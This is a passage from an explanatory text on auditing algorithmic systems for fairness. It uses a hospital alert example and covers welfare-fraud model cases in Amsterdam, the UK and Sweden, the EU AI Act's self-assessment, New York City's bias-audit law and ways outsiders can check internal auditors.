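The owner of a finding should be one person with the power to fix its cause. If the hospital assigned this finding to the data scientists, they could do little about record software that another department buys and manages.

If the supplier restores the notes on time, that shows only that it did the work, although many organisations would be tempted to close the finding at that point. The auditors can check within weeks whether the repair helped by running stored records through the repaired software, using the notes as they stood at the time. A test on live patients takes longer, because a few months of data are too imprecise to show whether the gap has closed. The hospital should therefore list the finding as "repaired, awaiting retest" until it has enough patients for that test, and keep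 the four-hourly examinations until the early results look good.

### Accepting a risk formally

Managers sometimes keep a system running despite a known problem. Suppose the supplier needs six months to restore the notes, and the medical director wants to keep using the alert. Over those six months, it would miss about 15 more patients who need an interpreter than it would if its miss rate were the same for both groups, though the nurses' examinations might find some of them. A formal acceptance is a signed record of the decision to continue. It should state the expected harm, the alternatives that management rejected, the protection in place and an expiry date, because a six-month exception can easily become permanent without one.

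Whoever signs to accept a risk must have the authority to do so. The hospital's board approved the 5-point limit, so a manager should not be able to accept 15 points alone. Under the IIA's standards, an audit head who thinks management has accepted too much risk must discuss it with senior managers and, if they cannot agree, tell the board, but does not have to solve the problem. If managers sign nothing and miss the deadline, the standards require the audit head to judge whether management has in effect accepted the risk by delay.

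Risk acceptance comes from fields where an organisation mostly risks its own money. When a hospital accepts a fairness gap, patients bear the risk, usually without having agreed to it. The record should therefore also state who could be harmed and whether anyone consulted them. If the gap is unlawful, signing the acceptance doesn't change that.

### Amsterdam dropped its model after a pilot

Three European public bodies have had their welfare-fraud models checked for bias, and the results became public. No internal audit function carried out any of these checks.

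In 2021, Amsterdam set out to show that it could use AI ethically to detect welfare fraud. Its model, Smart Check, used 15 data points about each application to decide whether it needed further investigation. City staff checked the model themselves. According to the city's register entry, their analysis showed that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, including age, country of birth and nationality. In the entry, the city also promised to decide after a pilot whether the new way of working was better for its citizens.

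The city revised the model after early tests showed bias. But in a pilot with real applications, some biases remained, including one against women, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The city concluded that the system was still not fair and effective, and scrapped it. *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a newsletter article from The Digital Speaker, states that the bias had moved from migrants and men to Dutch nationals and women. If so, correcting the bias against some groups created bias against others, and a retest that covered only the original groups would have missed it.

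The public knows about the case because the city released several versions of the model and its pilot data after a records request. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated both and published their account in 2025.

### The UK department kept its model running

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to look for fraud in requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main British welfare benefit. An advance is a loan that helps new claimants until their first payment. The model refers the requests it rates riskiest to an employee, who approves or rejects them. The employee does not see a risk score or know that the referral came from the model.

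Signs of unequal treatment appeared early. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that the National Audit Office, the British public spending watchdog, noted some evidence of bias towards older claimants and weekly fairness checks in response. In February 2024, an internal analysis found statistically significant disparities for every characteristic it covered, including age, disability, marital status and nationality. The public learned this only when the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the document under freedom of information law, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. In its annual report, DWP had mentioned a fairness analysis and said the results did not "present any immediate concerns", but did not publish them, according to Public Law Project's *DWP's annual report leaves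 many questions about AI and automation unanswered*.

DWP promised to publish its analysis after criticism from Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, and did so in July 2025. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) covers the year to March 2025. It is again an internal analysis by the department that runs the model. DWP compared how often the model referred each group and how often staff rejected the referred requests, which it counted as correct referrals. A figure of 1 means the same rate as in the comparison group:

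| Group | Compared with | Referral by the model | Referral correct | DWP's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | Consistent |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | Consistent |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | Inconsistent |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | Inconsistent |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | Inconsistent |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | Consistent |
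| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 | Consistent |

The model referred people aged 66 and over at 49 times the rate of the comparison group, but this age group made up only 0.1% of the data.

DWP compared groups by two ratios, one for how often the model referred them and one for how often those referrals were correct. It regarded a result as good if both ratios were above 1 or both were below 1. This is a weak test because it ignores how far each ratio is from 1. The model referred couples almost as often as single claimants, but referrals of couples were correct only about a quarter as often. DWP still called the result good because both ratios were below 1.

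The test also doesn't show how many honest people in each group are referred. DWP did not publish the underlying rates, so suppose the model refers 10 of every 1,000 requests from UK nationals and staff approve 8 of them. At DWP's ratios, the model would refer about 23 of every 1,000 requests from non-UK nationals, and staff would approve about 18. Non-UK nationals would then face more than twice as many needless checks, even though a referral is about as likely to be correct in either group. Rejections are also an imperfect measure of fraud, because a prejudiced reviewer would make the model look more accurate for the people the model treats unfairly.

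Age was the only legally protected characteristic that DWP could measure. Too few of the referred claimants had answered its optional equality questions for it to compare groups by race or sex. Amnesty International argued in evidence to MPs that DWP may have created systems that nobody can test for discrimination. DWP does not treat nationality, reported illness or being in a couple as substitutes for protected characteristics.

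Despite the gaps, DWP saw "minimal concerns" about discrimination and judged it reasonable to keep using the model. It planned to retrain the model to reduce the age and nationality gaps, then measure them again. In effect, DWP publicly accepted the risk. Its reasons included the human decision on every case, a median delay of only one day for approved requests, and a model about three times as good at finding fraud as random selection. But it set no deadline for retraining and no limit on how large a gap it would tolerate afterwards. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's public record of the algorithm, published in December 2025, includes a general rule that the department retrains the model if a fairness assessment identifies disparities, but it sets no deadline either.

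*What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the model was still in use in April 2026. The model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years, through about 7,000 rejected requests. This seems to weaken the case for accepting the risk, although the department credits its wider controls with preventing much more fraud. DWP was due to explain the retraining in an "effectiveness assessment" during 2026. DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), dated 10 July, is about that assessment.

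In August, the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens who live in the UK under the Brexit agreements, decided to take no further action on the model. According to the IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), DWP showed IMA staff classified information that assured them the model does not use nationality as a risk factor. This does not rule out a nationality gap, because a model can produce one through other information about a claim, and DWP had measured such a gap. The IMA also cited DWP's own fairness assessment and reports by other public bodies, but outsiders cannot check how much the classified evidence adds to these.

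In October, an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, and what the rates were by protected characteristic. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records DWP's reply that it does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". This may be accurate, since the advances model refers payment requests to staff for a decision, but the MP received no figures on any group. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that by November DWP was testing another model, which selects existing Universal Credit claims for review. The department again says that staff will make every decision.

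### Sweden's agency rejected a finding and stopped seven years later

Since 2013, the Swedish Social Insurance Agency had given benefit applicants a risk score, and a high score automatically triggered an investigation. One of its models covered payments to parents who stay at home with a sick child. In 2018, ISF, a separate supervisory authority, compared each group's share of the mistakes found in a random sample with its share of those found through the model. It concluded that the model "in its current design does not pass for equal treatment". The agency rejected this conclusion and questioned whether ISF had used an accepted test.

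ISF was the most independent checker in the three cases, but the agency kept using the model despite its finding. Lighthouse Reports (2024) found that the agency also kept using the system after its own data protection officer questioned its legality in 2020.

Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet later obtained ISF's data on 6,129 people whom the agency had investigated in 2017. The agency had chosen 1,047 of them at random, and the model had chosen the rest. In the random sample, women made no more mistakes than men, but the model selected women more than 1.5 times as often. Among people who had made no mistake, it flagged women more than 1.7 times as often as men, and people with a foreign background 2.4 times as often as those with a Swedish one. Its flags were 1.2 times as likely to be correct for people with a foreign background, which could be used to defend flagging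 them more often. The same defence doesn't work for women, because flags were slightly less likely to be correct for them than for men.

After ISF's report, the agency designed its own fairness procedure:

1. Compare each group's share of a random sample with its share of the people the model selects. The model fails for that group if the share doubles, halves or changes by more than 30 percentage points.
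2. If the model fails, compare the group's share of the people selected with its share of the people selected correctly. A difference of more than 10 points is another failure.
3. If the model fails again, a unit in the legal department decides whether the agency can use it anyway.

The limits are very loose. If women made up half of the random sample, they could make up almost 75% of the people selected and still pass the first step. When the journalists applied the procedure to the 2017 data, only university graduates failed the first step, because their share had halved, and every group passed the second. The agency could therefore have cleared the model that ISF had found unequal. It is unclear whether the agency ever used the procedure. It refused to disclose any results or say how often the legal unit had approved a model that failed, so outsiders could not judge how it accepted such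 risks.

The journalists published their findings in November 2024, and the Swedish data protection authority began an inspection in June 2025. The welfare agency took the model out of use during the inspection. The authority then closed the case because the risks had ceased, so it never ruled on whether the model discriminated. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model* reports a spokesperson as saying that the agency stopped using the model so that it could assess whether the model complied with the EU's new AI law. The spokesperson said the agency had no plans to resume, partly because employers now send it data on absences, which it expects to be fairly accurate.

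### Which findings led to change

The auditor's independence does not explain the outcomes. Amsterdam's staff checked their own project and the city dropped it, while a separate Swedish authority reported unequal treatment and the agency kept using its system for seven years.

The timing of the finding seems to have mattered more. Amsterdam had promised to decide at the end of its pilot whether to go ahead, so the results arrived while the city still had to make that choice. In Britain and Sweden, the models were already in routine use, and doing nothing meant keeping them. The hospital can create a similar decision point for its live alert by having approval expire each year unless the board renews it after seeing the fairness results.

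Both agencies that kept their models could also argue about what the results meant. The Swedish agency disputed ISF's measure after the report came out, and DWP applied a loose definition of a good outcome. Both pointed out that a human makes the final decision. This defence is stronger in the British case, where the typical delay for an approved request was one day, than in the Swedish case, where investigations left some parents without money for basic needs. But human review does not make the selection fair. If the checker and the operator had agreed on an acceptance criterion beforehand, they would have had less to dispute.

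Outside pressure also came before the main changes in these two countries. DWP published its figures after MPs criticised it, and the Swedish agency withdrew its model during a regulator's inspection. The timing does not prove that the pressure was decisive in either case.

What an organisation would lose by stopping may explain its decision as much as the fairness findings do. Amsterdam's model had also performed worse than hoped at finding the right applications to investigate, so the city lost little by giving it up. The Swedish agency had a new source of data to replace its model. DWP believed its model worked and saw no better alternative, since checking every applicant's evidence would burden many honest people. None of the cases shows an organisation giving up a system it still considered effective and necessary solely because an internal check found it unfair.

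Three cases cannot show how often findings lead to change. All three concern the detection of welfare fraud by European public bodies, and they became public through information requests, political pressure or journalism. A bank has little reason to announce that its auditors found an unfair credit model and got it fixed quickly, and even less reason to announce that it suppressed such a finding. Organisations rarely publish their internal audits, so outsiders cannot count either kind of case.

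The hospital's board can get better evidence about its own organisation by asking for a list of every fairness finding from the past five years, with the original gap, the gap at the retest, the number of missed deadlines, and the name of anyone who accepted the risk.

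## Checks from outside the organisation

A hospital's board can demand a list of past fairness findings, but patients, regulators and journalists usually cannot. Much of the dispute over whether internal audit is enough comes from this difference.

Defenders of internal audit argue that insiders have better access and can act earlier. The hospital's own auditors can read the code, the patient records and the committee's emails, and they can have a faulty design corrected before launch. An outside investigator usually starts after a system has harmed people, and may never learn who made the decision that caused the harm.

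Critics of internal audit object that the auditors and the people they audit all depend on the hospital's reputation, and that the hospital can keep secret any gap the auditors find. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which independent outsiders tended to produce better audits than internal teams or hired contractors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders are right to distrust companies that check their own work, given the record of that approach in other industries.

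The two sides have different readers in mind. Internal audit may be all a board needs, because a board that receives an honest report of a 15-point gap can order a repair. But a patient who wants to know whether the alert is safe learns nothing from a report kept inside the organisation. Raji and colleagues, who argued for internal audits in 2020, treated them as one part of a wider system of checks. Lawmakers in the European Union and New York City have designed the rest of that system in nearly opposite ways.

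### The EU lets most providers assess themselves

Under the EU AI Act, the main responsibility falls on the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A hospital that built its own alert would normally count as the provider. Before a high-risk system goes into use, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, which include practices to detect and correct harmful bias.

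For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, no outsider takes part. As the European Commission's *Article 43* page explains, providers of these systems follow a procedure called internal control. It does not involve a notified body, which is an outside organisation with official authority to assess products. The provider makes three checks, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* sets out:

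1. Its quality management system complies with the Act.
2. The technical documentation shows that the AI system meets the requirements for high-risk systems.
3. The design process and the plan for monitoring the system after its release match the documentation.

The Annex VI assessment is weaker than an internal audit because it does not require the people who make the checks to be separate from those who built the system, or to report to a board. Its three checks also concern documents and processes, so a vendor could complete them without knowing how its product treats patients at a particular hospital. A provider could ask its internal auditors to review the assessment, as long as they had not carried it out themselves.

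Notified bodies play a larger part in assessing some other kinds of AI system. Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, need one unless they fully apply official technical standards. AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, goes through the procedure in those laws, which may involve a notified body. The hospital's alert could fall into this category. The Commission can also extend outside assessment to the other listed uses, but it must first consider how well internal control has prevented harm and whether there are enough notified bodies.

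As of December 2026, these duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and the national arrangements for assessment were late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, delays of 16 and 12 months according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

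A system already on the market by then must meet the requirements only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private bank could therefore keep using a 2026 credit model for years without anyone having to assess it under the Act.

The same regulation already helps fairness auditors by extending the Act's permission to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. Since July 2026, this permission has covered organisations that use high-risk systems as well as those that provide them. One condition is that no other party may access the data. Lawyers may disagree about whether a hired auditor counts as another party, but the condition makes the work easier for an organisation's own auditors than for outsiders.

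### New York requires an independent auditor

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using software to screen job applicants or employees seeking promotion unless the software has had a bias audit within the past year. The law defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. The detailed rules took effect on 5 July 2023, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023).

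AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) reproduces these rules. They require an auditor to be capable of objective and impartial judgement, and they disqualify anyone who:

- has taken part in using, developing or distributing the tool
- works for the employer or the vendor at any point during the audit
- has a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in the employer or the vendor at any point during the audit.

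An internal audit function cannot meet this test, because its members are employees. But the rules let employers choose and pay their auditors, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did before the experiment that reformed their audits. The rules also set no waiting period, so a manager who resigned could immediately start auditing the former employer's software, provided that the manager had never worked with it.

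The auditor mainly calculates a few ratios. If the tool selects candidates, these are the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two. If the tool scores candidates, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor must also report the number of people excluded because their category is unknown, and may omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The employer then publishes a summary on its website.

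The median can be a poor guide to who gets an interview. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median, the women's impact ratio is 48/52, or 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest-scoring applicants, and 14 are men and 6 are women, the ratio for interviews is 6/14, or 0.43. An audit of the scores would need to report only the first figure.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.43 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might still face a claim under other discrimination laws. Groves and colleagues describe the reasoning that publication would help job seekers make informed choices, and that the threat to employers' and vendors' reputations would push them towards fairer tools.

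### What researchers found in New York

Publication can have these effects only if people can find the audits. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The team found audit reports from 18 employers and the required notices to applicants from 13.

The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers decide for themselves whether they use a tool in any of these ways, so two firms with identical software can reach different answers. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is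 breaking the law or falls outside it. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The published results also looked suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Yet according to Wright and colleagues, auditors told Groves's team that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold, and some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had removed its audit, which showed ratios below 0.8, from its website before the study began, and did not respond when the researchers contacted it.

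In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined the quality of the audits that employers did publish. They collected all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. In 83% of these, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. In the extreme case where all the unknown applicants belonged to a single group, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. When the researchers instead assumed that the unknown applicants were distributed across groups like the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

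Many audits also revealed little about the employer that published them. Employers may pool their data with other users of the same tool, and readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer itself. Reports on the websites of JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably included results from the same analyses of tools from the vendor HireVue.

Another 16% of the audit reports used test data, which the rules allow when an employer has too few real applicants for a statistically significant audit. Some auditors produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Others used test data that gave every group the same selection rate. Neither method seems able to show how a tool treats people.

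Even so, 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8, so a fair number of employers published unflattering figures. This is compatible with the earlier count of nine in 386, because one audit can contain many ratios and the later study covered more audits.

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners, whose accounts help explain the weaknesses. The law binds employers, but vendors often hold the data, and one auditor had to be "kind of aggressive" to get it. Another auditor's client had no data on gender and assumed that half the applicants were women. The city gave so little guidance on choosing data that a dishonest auditor could easily have picked records that produced excellent results.

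The interviewees also disagreed about independence. Some thought auditors could advise clients on how to reduce bias, while others thought auditors who did so would then be auditing their own advice. Some employers had conducted early audits in-house because they considered another department independent enough, but the final rules exclude the employer's own employees as auditors.

Most of these failures come from the design of the law rather than the use of outside auditors. Employers decide whether the law covers them, vendors have no duty to cooperate, and poor results have no direct consequence. The law did allow researchers to examine 116 audits and find their faults, which rarely happens with internal audits.

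### The state checked the city's checks

A careful regulator could have caught many of these problems. DCWP reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). In the review, published in December 2025, the Comptroller called the city's enforcement ineffective.

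Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned audit quality, auditors' independence, data and methods, and publication. The firms behind both accounts have a commercial interest in stricter enforcement. DLA Piper advises employers on compliance, and Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits.

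DCWP acts mainly on complaints, so the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's information line. Three-quarters of the calls about hiring software never reached DCWP, and in one case the city told the caller to complain to the employer. DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It will consult the city's technology office and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate those the Comptroller had identified.

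New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) ordered a study of how these tools affect employees. In August, City & State (2026) reported on another review by the Comptroller, which covered AI that the city government itself uses. The city had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023, and it still relied on its agencies to report which AI tools they had.

Illinois regulates the outcome of AI use rather than requiring an audit. Since 1 January 2026, its human rights law has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to notify people about its use, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

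### Why an organisation may prefer not to know

An employer that pays for an audit and then hides it may be following legal advice. The maximum penalty under Local Law 144 is $1,500 per violation per day, which Wright and colleagues put at $547,500 a year. A private discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published impact ratio of 0.6 gives the plaintiff evidence to build a case on. If publication raised an employer's chance of losing a $20 million case by 5 percentage points, it would add $1 million to the employer's expected costs.

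The same reasoning can discourage an organisation from measuring anything. If the hospital never compares sensitivity by language, it has no record that the alert misses more of the patients who need an interpreter. If it makes the comparison and one of those patients dies after the alert fails to send a page, the family's lawyer may obtain the audit report and argue that the hospital knew about the disparity.

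Not knowing about a disparity protects an organisation less than it may seem to. A disparate-impact claim does not require the employer to have known about the disparity, and the family's lawyer could ask for the log of pages and have an expert calculate the gap. The most damaging document is probably a report that nobody acted on. A hospital that finds a gap in March, protects the affected patients in April and repairs the alert by June has evidence of reasonable care. That is a good reason to repair quickly, but the hospital still risks claims from patients about the period before the repair.

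### Privilege, safe harbours and confidential reports

**Legal privilege** is the remedy that organisations can use without a change in the law. In the United States, it generally keeps confidential communications out of court if their purpose is to obtain legal advice. DLA Piper suggests that employers have outside lawyers conduct a privileged review of their existing bias audits. An employer may examine its software more honestly if it does not fear that the review will be used in court.

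But privilege normally protects the communication, not the underlying facts, so an opponent could still obtain the log of pages. An organisation can also lose the protection by sharing the report, which discourages the outside checks that would make the report credible. The hospital could treat its yearly sensitivity figures as ordinary business records and claim privilege only for its lawyers' opinion of their legal meaning.

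A **safe harbour** is a rule that protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body had offered one to employers that publish audits under a local law. US credit law has a narrow version for lenders that test themselves for discrimination, for example by sending trained testers to pose as applicants. Opponents generally cannot obtain the results as long as the lender corrects any likely violation. This protection does not cover analysis of existing loan files, so it would not apply to most of a fairness audit.

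Brundage and colleagues also recommend safe harbours for auditing and safety research done in good faith. In return, they want auditors to follow established best practices, and they warn against leaving a gap in liability. A broad safe harbour could deprive people harmed by an unfair system of their best evidence. A narrower rule might keep the audit report out of court only if the organisation repaired the system by a deadline. Under such a rule, victims could still sue over the harm and use the original records.

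**Confidential reporting** gives the full findings to a regulator but not to the public. Brundage and colleagues propose giving outsiders a shortened or redacted report, and giving the complete one to the board, executives and, in some cases, regulators. In a related provision, the EU's July regulation lets national bodies that enforce non-discrimination law obtain documents kept under the AI Act from the market surveillance authority.

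This protects trade secrets and patients' privacy, but it depends on the regulator reading the reports carefully. DCWP overlooked most of the potential problems in public audits. Researchers and the Comptroller showed this by reading the same audits, which the researchers could not have done if the audits had been confidential.

### Testing the internal auditors

Outsiders do not have to repeat an organisation's whole audit programme to find out whether it is reliable. At the hospital, they could test it in three ways:

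| Outside check | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the calculations for some audits | Wrong figures, missing patients | An unsuitable fairness objective |
| Review the auditors' files | Softened findings, thin evidence | Systems that nobody audited |
| Publish the scope of the audits | Neglected systems, postponed audits | False results in the audits that took place |

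Like the hospital's own auditors, an outside statistician who repeats a calculation should obtain the list of patients independently, because otherwise the check would only confirm the arithmetic.

A file review is better at revealing pressure. An early draft might state that the alert "breaches the board's criterion", while the final report mentions "an opportunity to improve". There could be a good reason for the change, such as new data, but the file should record that reason. The reviewer should choose the files, because the head of audit would naturally offer the best ones.

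*Frontier AI Auditing* offers more detailed rules for outside reviewers. It covers safety and security at the companies that build the most capable AI models, mainly misuse, unintended behaviour, theft and harmful social effects. Some of its ideas would also suit fairness audits, though it does not set out a method for them.

The four AI Assurance Levels indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and their conclusions mainly concern a particular system. At the higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole organisation. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, the best of current practice, as a baseline, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Level 4 would allow auditors to rule out significant deception by the company, but neither it nor level 3 is feasible yet.

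A reviewer of the hospital's audits could make a similar distinction in plain words. "We recalculated the figures from data that the hospital selected" gives readers much less assurance than "We obtained the records ourselves and interviewed the nurses". Neither statement would rule out that someone had deleted entries from the log.

The paper's rules on conflicts of interest are stricter than New York's. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. People who moved between companies and audit firms would have to observe a waiting period. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

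A separate body, modelled on the US board that supervises the auditors of listed companies, would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Several of the proposal's authors work for organisations that assess AI models and would gain from greater demand for audits, though the rules would also constrain those organisations.

Publishing the scope of internal audits is the least expensive of these checks and reveals little confidential information. Each year, the hospital could list its high-stakes AI systems, the date of each one's last fairness audit, the acceptance criterion, and the number of findings past their deadline. It would not have to publish the findings. Patients' groups could then see, for instance, that the auditors had examined the appointment software three times but had never examined the deterioration alert, and could ask the board why.
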